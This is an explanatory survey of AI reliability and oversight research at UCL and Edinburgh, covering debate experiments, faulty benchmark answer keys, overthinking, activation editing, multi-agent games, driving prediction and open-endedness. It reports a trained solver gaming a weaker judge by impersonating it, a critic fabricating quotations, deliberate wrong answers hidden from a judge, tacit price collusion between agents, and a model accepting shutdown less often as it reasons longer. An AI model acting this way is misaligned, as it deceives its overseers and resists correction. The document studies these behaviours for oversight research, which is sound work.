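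The counterfactual test misses words that change the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself. Suppose that inserting the word "anxious" into Mrs Khan's notes cuts the probability that the assistant calls her urgent from 90% to 55%. The test would not register this large effect because the answer is still "urgent". To address this, Noah Siegel of UCL and Google DeepMind and his co-author Heess measure the whole shift in the probabilities and correlate it with what the explanations mention, in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel and Heess, 2024). Their measure also addresses explanations that repeat the entire input. Such an explanation would mention every inserted word and never fail the older test, but its mentions would not vary with the words' influence. On three tasks with Llama 2 models, the new measure picked up aspects of faithfulness that the older one missed.

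Other tests use the model to check itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), researchers asked a model to edit a text so that its answer would change, then gave it the edited text in a fresh session. Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only when judging whether film reviews were positive, and Falcon did badly throughout. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts this method by having the model rewrite its explanation to support a different answer. The original explanation counts as faithful if the rewritten one changes the model's answer. This seems a weaker test, because it shows that the model follows an explanation it is given, not that the original explanation guided the original answer.

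The same doubt applies to the long written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. The 2026 paper from Toni's group treats this reasoning as a potentially unfaithful justification and cites several studies of its limitations, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). But text that is unreliable as an explanation can still reveal information about the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems without letting a judge notice. Early in training, its visible solutions sometimes included lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

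### The UCL debate experiment

Debate deals with an unreliable explanation by testing it against a rival one. It is a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

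Akbir Khan of UCL led a large test of this assumption, and the UCL DARK Lab, a reinforcement learning group, hosts the code. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, each defended one answer over three rounds, writing at the same time and using at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations. To make the debaters stronger, the researchers sampled 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive.

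For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. From a group of 30 people, the researchers selected 21 as human judges because they agreed with one another and explained their decisions well. These judges made 953 judgements in the test phase.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
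|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The human figure in the last column comes from an earlier study of the same kind of question. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The judges' confidence helped to identify correct verdicts. When the researchers dropped the verdicts in which people were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

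Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters won more often when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones, so better debaters made judges more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had found the same contrast in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* when they replaced weak AI debaters and consultants with skilled humans. Consultancy must eventually fail as consultants become more persuasive, because they argue for the right answer only half the time. If a consultant convinced every judge, the judges would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

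The experiment had narrow conditions, most of which Khan and colleagues acknowledge. The debaters were "stronger" than the judge only because they could read the story, whereas a future system might reason in ways that the judge cannot follow. The models had also received training that favours honesty, and a deceptive model might argue differently. The result also depended on verified quotations, because a debater could otherwise have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right.

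The choice of baseline matters too. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it read the story itself. Someone who asked it for the answer and believed it would probably have done better than the people who judged debates, who scored 88%, although the two sets of questions were not identical. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this arrangement open consultancy, and mentions no public test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a modern model. Open consultancy works only if the model is honest, however, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who uses AI today is often deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, so consultancy reflects current practice more realistically.

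### The theory of debate

Khan's judges read whole transcripts, whereas the stricter 2018 proposal has the judge check only one small claim. A debater who defends a large claim breaks it into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for the judge to check. With ten subclaims at each step, six steps cover a million small claims. Checking one is enough if the opponent can always find a false subclaim where there is one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result that, with perfect players, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

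Real opponents cannot always find the false subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits this into 100 subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a different part of the range from 2 to its square root. The number is actually the product of two large primes. The honest opponent can quickly test that it isn't prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. Exactly one subclaim is false and the opponent can only guess which, so the dishonest debater wins 99 times in 100. The dishonest debater need not know which subclaim is false either.

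In the 2025 protocol, the opponent gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to name the false one. Here it could give each a 99% chance of being true. That adds up to one expected error, which is enough to contradict the claim that the number is prime. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the honest side can then win with about as much computing power as the dishonest side if its argument is stable, meaning roughly that tiny errors in those probabilities don't make it collapse. Whether honest arguments about medicine or policy are stable in this sense is an open question. The 2026 paper also raises a separate concern, that an honest debater who follows the rules may still reveal information it should withhold.

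In the theoretical paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) count the minimum number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly, and find that very few are enough. This is encouraging because human time is limited, but the result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about those bits.

### Is a convincing argument evidence of a true one?

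The strength of a debate win as evidence depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, and the judge sides with the truth in a share *a* of debates. The odds that the winning answer is right are then *a*/(1 − *a*). For the human judges in Khan's experiment, this gives 0.88/0.12, or about 7 to 1. For the language-model judges, the odds are about 3 to 1. At *a* = 0.5 the odds are even, so a win is no evidence that the answer is right.

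Later experiments removed some of the help that Khan's judges had. The judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study began with no strong opinion, which the researchers listed as a limitation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about a technology such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote. Human judges chose the true statement of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, which gives final odds of only 1.4 to 1.

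Part of that rise may not be due to debate, because a group that starts below 50% would also improve by guessing. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it could not have gained this way, and it ended at 48.8%. The gap of about nine points between the final scores is a fairer measure of debate's effect. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate, at 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy.

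Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, so the arguments it favoured were slightly more likely to be false than true. Carro and colleagues also had panels of identical models discuss their verdicts. In panels of three, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer changed its verdict 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in holding the wrong one. In panels of different models, the lone judge changed its verdict more often when it was wrong. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

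Style can sway human judges even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side tried to manipulate the judges with padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to what they hear first. These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one language model. The effects might also cancel out if both sides used the same techniques, so the danger is greatest when the dishonest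 side is more willing to use them.

Training a model to persuade is a much harder test of the link between persuasion and truth than picking the best of 16 arguments. In the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, including Siegel, a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged the solutions. Without an opponent, the solver learned to persuade the judge without being right, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

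The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. A checker like the one in Khan's experiment would catch invented quotations, but not the critic's habit of quibbling about the wording of the problem.

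Kenton and colleagues also tested whether knowing the truth is enough to be convincing, by using the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. These experiments used mathematics problems, where researchers can look up the answer and work out how often the judge was right. They cannot calculate *a* for questions with no answer key, where debate would be most useful.

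## Reliable language models and autonomous vehicles at Edinburgh

Researchers in the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics have studied reliability, mostly on tasks with known correct answers. A reliable language model is correct and consistent, giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. It also indicates uncertainty with confidence levels that match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

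Signalling doubt can help users as much as extra accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If it expresses the same confidence in every answer, the user cannot tell which to check. If it flags 150 answers as doubtful, and 80 of the errors are among them, a user who checks those 150 has 20 errors left in the 850 unchecked answers, or 2.4%.

As in the hospital example, reliability doesn't prove that a system won't fail, because a sample can miss rare failures. It also doesn't make the system aligned, since an assistant can rank patients consistently and confidently by the wrong criterion.

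### Checking the answer key

A test can measure correctness only if its own answers are correct. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was one of the most popular tests of language models in 2024. It is now too easy for newer models, but the method researchers used to find its faults is still useful. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions by hand, 100 drawn at random from each subject. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key agreed.

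More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, and the researchers estimated the share for the whole test at 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions, including about 30 with the wrong answer in the key. One virology answer recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, software had split long questions in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and option D disappeared. The law questions were based on American law, but this wasn't stated.

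If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a model that makes no mistakes could score as low as 93.5%, and differences between models near that level mean little. A worse model can even score higher if it gives the same wrong answers as the key. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the test during training, since a model that worked out the answers should have given a different answer where the key was wrong.

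The effect on rankings is less clear than the paper suggests. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to first once they removed the faulty questions. But the 16th place comes from a long public leaderboard, and the first place from a comparison of only ten models, among which it had ranked eighth before the removal. Only 43 virology questions remained, so a single question separated the joint first place (0.93) from the joint fifth (0.91). Removing bad questions can't by itself explain another of their examples, GPT-4's fall from 0.91 to 0.43 in human sexuality, because at least 84% of the questions would have had to be bad. A difference in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers seems more likely. The rise in virology scores is better supported. All ten models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the published test and between 0.86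 and 0.93 on its sound questions, so the original scores badly understated what the models could do.

The experts' judgements are fairly dependable. Three annotators compared their verdicts on five error-prone subjects using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether a question had any fault ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic. The team also tried to find the faults automatically with language models, but this proved difficult.

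### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers often improve models by letting them write out more reasoning before they answer, which raises accuracy on most tests. Aryo Gema, who led the MMLU study, then looked for tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy. He did this work at Edinburgh and in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. His co-authors included Edinburgh's Beatrice Alex and Pasquale Minervini and several Anthropic researchers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In "controlled overthinking" they asked for more or less reasoning, using prompts such as "think harder" and a limit on length. In "natural overthinking" they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

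The simplest task had 2,500 questions whose answer was always 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural condition when there were five distractions. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. When the distractions were Python code, o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled condition, while Opus 4 dropped to about 80%.

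In a variant, the questions resembled famous puzzles. In one, models were told that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began complicated calculations, although the answer is 1. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because they disguised the puzzle.

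In another task, which used real data, the models had to predict the grades of 500 students from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it did not reason, but shifted towards sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Giving it 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

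The natural condition compares answers to the same question, but it cannot show whether long reasoning causes errors or whether models reason for longer when they have already gone wrong. On 200 logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives where or does what, the longest answers were the least accurate. In many of them, the model tested one hypothesis after another and doubted correct deductions. But when the researchers asked for longer reasoning on the same puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's changes mostly stayed within the margin of error. On these puzzles, long reasoning therefore looks at least partly like a symptom of going wrong. The evidence that it causes errors is stronger in the counting task, where Opus 4 also got worse with longer reasoning when the researchers set the budget.

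These results come from 2025 models on tasks that the researchers built to provoke failure. On standard arithmetic tests, Gema and colleagues found that scores did not decline with longer reasoning. The results may not carry over to newer models, but the method of testing the same question at several reasoning lengths does, since a score at one length may not hold at another.

### Editing a model's activations

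A language model hallucinates when it produces false statements that read like fact. This may happen because the model never learned the fact, in which case it should express doubt. It may also produce something false despite holding the relevant information internally. Edinburgh's research on spectral editing is most promising for this second case, because spectral editing changes how a model uses its internal signals without teaching it anything new.

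As a model processes text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents a four-step procedure for altering these numbers while the model is running, without changing its weights.

1. Collect prompts with examples of good answers (truthful ones, say) and bad answers (hallucinated ones), and record the activations for the prompt alone, *h*, for the good example, *h⁺*, and for the bad example, *h⁻*.
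2. Compute two tables of covariances, which record how strongly each number in *h* rises and falls with each number in *h⁺* and in *h⁻*.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the combinations of numbers, or directions, in which two sets of data vary together most strongly. This gives a ranked list of directions for each table.
4. When the model answers a new question, project its activations so as to keep the directions that vary most with the good examples and suppress those that vary most with the bad ones.

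Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first varying with truthful answers and the second with hallucinated ones. Projection would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). In a real model, each direction mixes thousands of numbers, and truthful and hallucinated answers share many directions because both must be grammatical and on topic. Suppressing too much would therefore also damage good answers. A linear method can also miss curved patterns, so the researchers added a version that first transforms the activations with a non-linear function.

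They tested the method on six language models, using benchmarks for truthfulness and social bias, and reported improvements with limited harm to other abilities. The title uses the word "alignment", though false and biased answers are also failures of reliability. The method depends entirely on the examples, so anyone who swapped the good and bad ones could use it to make a model less truthful.

### Agents in games

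A model that is reliable on its own may behave differently when it interacts with other models. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen of Edinburgh won a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute to study this in a project called "Understanding and Improving the Behaviour of AI Agents in Competitive and Cooperative Games". According to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the grants provide up to £200,000 per project over 12 months, and this area of research aims to understand how competition or collusion between agents might emerge when no designer intended it.

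A pricing game shows why that is plausible. Suppose two shops each let an AI agent set a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. If both charge the low price, each earns 1. On a single day the low price is always better. But if the rival responds to undercutting by charging the low price for ever, an agent that counts each day's earnings as worth *d* times the previous day's compares

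3/(1 − *d*) with 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

The high price is more profitable in the long run whenever *d* is more than 1/3. Two agents told only to maximise long-run profit could therefore keep prices high without exchanging a message, and customers would pay more. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem, since each would be doing its job accurately and consistently. Games suit this research because the experimenter sets the payoffs, and so can calculate which outcomes are collusive, then change the rules and see whether the behaviour changes.

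### Inferring where another driver is going

Driverless cars face a similar problem, because a safe decision depends on what other drivers are about to do. Stefano Albrecht's group at Edinburgh worked on this with Five AI, a British driverless-car company. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) presented a system called IGP2, which assumes that drivers have a goal, such as a particular exit, and drive roughly as well as they can towards it. A manoeuvre that would be pointless for one goal is therefore evidence that the driver has a different one.

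For each possible goal *g*, the system makes two plans. One is the best path to *g* from where it first saw the car, with reward *r̂*. The other follows what the car actually did and then continues to *g* as well as possible, with reward *r̄*. Rewards depend on driving time, smoothness, the sharpness of turns and the distance to the car in front. The likelihood of the observed driving, if the goal is *g*, is

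*L(g)* = exp(*r̄* − *r̂*).

If a driver has taken the best path to a goal so far, the shortfall is 0 and the goal's likelihood is 1. The likelihood falls as the shortfall grows. To get the probability of each goal, the system multiplies the goal's likelihood by its prior probability, the probability it had before the car did anything, and divides the result by the total for all goals.

A car on a roundabout might move to the outside lane and slow down. If it is leaving at the next exit, this is the best path, so the likelihood is 1. If it is going further round, the lane change and braking are unnecessary and reduce its reward by, say, 2 units, so the likelihood is exp(−2), about 0.135. With equal priors, the probability that the car will leave is 1/(1 + 0.135), about 0.88, and a car waiting to enter can start to move.

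The probability of 0.88 depends on the prior probabilities and reward scale chosen in advance. If only one car in ten uses the exit, the same evidence gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), or about 0.45, and pulling out would be reckless. Doubling all the rewards would square the likelihood of 0.135 and raise the 0.88 to 0.98. Albrecht and colleagues used equal priors and set the reward scale by hand. They showed that the probability of the true goal rises as evidence accumulates, but they did not show that cars given a probability of 0.88 take the exit 88% of the time, as they would if the probabilities were accurate.

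IGP2 then plans its own route. Once a second, it runs 30 simulations of the next few manoeuvres and picks the action with the best results. Each simulation draws a goal and path for every other car according to their probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 on 100 variations of each of four traffic situations. They compared it with a version that uses only each car's most likely goal and path, one that predicts other cars will keep their lane and speed, and one that always gives way to oncoming traffic with priority. The table gives the average time in seconds.

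| Situation | IGP2 | Likeliest goal only | Constant speed | Always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead about to exit | 5.97 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road at a junction | 7.24 | 7.23 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 8.36 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 10.40 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

A version that considered only the most likely goal was slightly faster in two situations. The researchers altered the last two situations so that a car slowed as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated straight on. The faster version had collisions in 2–3% of runs, while IGP2 had none. This is a good argument for acting on the whole range of probabilities, although the true collision rate could still be around 1% after a few hundred runs without one. Planning can also miss rare behaviour because each round uses only 30 simulations. If a driver has a 2% chance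 of doing something dangerous, none of the 30 simulations will include it in 55% of rounds.

The experiments made goal recognition easier than it would be on a road, where human drivers hesitate, get lost and change their minds. The other cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, and a simulated detector gave a 90% probability to the manoeuvre each car was actually performing.

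Other drivers react to things that a driverless car cannot see. A car that stops at a junction may look as if it is about to turn across the traffic, when its driver is actually waiting for a vehicle hidden behind a lorry. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a system that infers hidden objects from such behaviour. If stopping would make no sense on an empty road, the system treats the stop as evidence that something is there, and estimates the driver's goal and the hidden object together. Another system, GRIT, infers goals with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. An engineer can trace every route through such a tree, which makes it far easier to verify than a large neural network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), the group tested GRIT on four urban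 scenarios from two datasets of vehicle trajectories.

Albrecht has since left Edinburgh. The podcast TalkRL introduced him as director of AI at a startup, DeepFlow, and the website of his Autonomous Agents Research Group now places him and the group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who co-authored IGP2 and also worked with Five AI, provides some continuity. His profile on the robotics site Robohub describes his research as helping robots to learn, adapt and keep control when they meet "the uncertain and the unknown". It lists him as director of Edinburgh's Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour and head of the governance node of a national programme on autonomous systems. He also contributed to a 2019 Five AI report on how to certify automated vehicles for British roads.

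### Does reliability reduce the gravest risks?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that they belong in AI safety. Companies already have a strong incentive to stop their models from miscounting fruit, because customers notice. On this view, the gravest risks come from people who misuse capable systems, or from systems that competently pursue the wrong goals. Greater reliability would, if anything, make both risks worse, for example by giving an attacker an assistant that doesn't hallucinate.

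Gema and colleagues asked models safety questions, including how they feel about being switched off, and varied how long the models reasoned. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, so a test using only short reasoning would have made it seem more compliant than it was. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed.

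That is weak evidence of danger. The researchers chose these questions because they showed a clear trend, while most of the other safety tasks gave flat or noisy results. The answers are also only statements on a multiple-choice test, and Sonnet 4 often wrote that the preference it expressed might not be real. But the reply requires only that a safety test can give different results under different conditions, which the experiment supports. Faulty answer keys matter for the same reason. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would mislead a government if its key were as bad as MMLU's in virology, where the errors made every model look less knowledgeable than it was.

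The objection is therefore strong against research that only makes models more accurate, which can mostly be left to companies. It is much weaker against research on when test results can be trusted, because decisions about the gravest risks also rely on tests. Driving is a separate case, because an unreliable prediction can kill someone directly, and that is a safety problem whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk.

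## Open-ended AI at UCL

The Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab at University College London studies systems that keep learning and producing new things, unlike the models in the Edinburgh experiments, which stayed the same throughout. DARK is a reinforcement learning group, so its systems, called agents, learn by trial and error from a reward, such as points in a game. It concentrates on complex environments that lack a reliable reward, where agents often have to devise their own lessons.

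### The lab and its leaders

Tim Rocktäschel, a professor of AI at UCL, leads DARK. He also led the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind for several years, but London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel* now lists that job among his past posts. He has kept his chair at UCL while co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, a company that, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving*, launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million from investors and a valuation of $4.65 billion.

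Besides Rocktäschel, UCL DARK Lab's *UCL Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab* lists Edward Grefenstette as an honorary professor, and Roberta Raileanu and Jack Parker-Holder as honorary lecturers. Grefenstette is a director of research at Google DeepMind, and Parker-Holder leads its World Models team, according to SXSW London's *Jack Parker-Holder*. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* that Silver, who is best known for the Go program AlphaGo and is not on DARK's staff list, had also left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

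Several of the lab's former students now work directly on safety. Akbir Khan, who led the debate experiment, went to Anthropic, and Robert Kirk went to AISI. Alexandra Souly, a former master's student, is on AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weak points, and has helped test models before release, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*.

In 2026 DARK became one of the five groups in BOLD, the laboratory led from Oxford. UKRI gave BOLD about £8 million initially and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. BOLD's leaders plan to run their separate labs as one and to publish their software, trained models and test data, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). Its three research themes are new training methods, AI that works with people, and robots. None is about safety as such, although the announcement promises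 systems that can "operate safely and effectively in the real world".

The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* names Nvidia and AMD as partners of BOLD. Both companies have also invested in Recursive, which had published no concrete technical results by May 2026.

### A definition in terms of prediction

People had used the word "open-ended" loosely for decades, mostly about evolution and simulations of it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a formal definition. Rocktäschel and Parker-Holder were among the co-authors. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one output after another. These could be pictures, theories or successive versions of a program. After seeing the first *t* outputs, the observer predicts output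 number *T*, and *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) is the size of the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E means the average over chance:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T′* > *T* such that E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T′*)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[*ℓ*(*t′*, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be something still harder to predict further ahead. But if the observer keeps watching, everything still to come gets easier to predict. The simplest error that behaves this way is *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*:

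| Outputs seen | Error on the 20th output | Error on the 30th output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 |

The errors rise from left to right, which is novelty, and fall from top to bottom, which is learnability.

Hughes and colleagues use a television that shows only random noise to explain why both conditions are necessary. A viewer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, after which later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The television therefore doesn't meet the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching it to channels with new, unrelated patterns of noise, each switch surprises the viewer. But the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the television doesn't meet the learnability condition.

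Whether a chess engine is open-ended depends on what counts as an output. A finished engine plays the same way in every game. Someone who studies its games gets better at predicting its moves, but the games don't become steadily more surprising, so the engine isn't open-ended. The successive versions of a program still learning by playing against itself are a better candidate. Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo was open-ended in this sense, because people could improve by studying it while later versions could still beat people who had studied the earlier ones. That is suggestive, but the definition concerns prediction, and losing to a program is different from failing to predict its moves. Chess and Go also have a finite number of positions, so the discoveries must eventually run out.

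The definition allows for this by including a time limit. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learned to solve new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion possible tasks to practise on, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of that length.

Human science looks like the clearest case. A physicist in 1850 would have found the quantum theory of the 1920s much harder to predict than the discoveries of the 1860s, and would have come closer to predicting it with another fifty years of results to study. Yet science fails a strict reading of the learnability condition, which requires every additional output to improve the prediction of every later one. A fraudulent experiment makes the next real discovery harder to predict, at least until somebody exposes the fraud. The condition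 makes more sense as a description of the long-run trend.

Memory sets another limit. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and eventually forgets the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow. The researchers think human technology has stayed open-ended because people compress what they know into a form they can remember collectively.

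Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs would surprise a mouse, which couldn't learn anything from them. An engineering student would also be surprised but could learn from them. A vastly more intelligent alien might understand every design and not be surprised. The observer also chooses how to measure the error, and so which features of an output are interesting. Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must fix this measure in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's real outputs and make up better ones.

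### How to give an agent an endless curriculum

An agent that trains in a single maze learns that maze. Training it in random mazes works better but wastes time, because many of them are too easy or have no way out. DARK's researchers have worked on generating lessons that stay just beyond what the agent can do, and their main tool is regret. The regret of an agent *π* in an environment *θ* is

Regret(*π*, *θ*) = *V*\*(*θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*),

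where *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the reward that the agent can expect there and *V*\*(*θ*) is the most that any agent could expect. Take three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, hard | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C, exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who wanted the agent to fail would choose maze C, from which the agent would learn nothing, while one who wanted high regret would choose maze B, where the agent does badly but could do much better. Once the agent had mastered B, its regret there would fall, and the designer would have to find or build another maze.

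Michael Dennis, who later co-authored the definition of open-endedness, and his colleagues proposed in 2020 that a program should play the designer, an approach called unsupervised environment design. The designer looks for the environment with the highest regret, while the agent tries to keep that highest regret as low as possible:

min over *π* of max over *θ* of Regret(*π*, *θ*).

If the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium.

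This minimax rule can sacrifice average performance. Suppose one agent has a regret of 0.05 in nine mazes and 0.6 in a tenth, while another has a regret of 0.2 in all ten. The first does better on average, with a mean regret of 0.105, but the rule selects the second because its highest regret is lower. For a robot that works near people, that is often the right choice. But the guarantee covers only environments that the designer can produce, so it does not cover stairs if the robot trained in a simulator without them.

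Researchers usually don't know the best possible reward in a new environment. Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent and comparing the two agents' scores. Prioritized Level Replay, which Minqi Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel published in 2021, needs only one agent. It keeps a list of the levels the agent has played and most often replays those from which the agent seems likely to learn most. To score a level, it compares the reward the agent expected at each point with what then happened. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn from that level.

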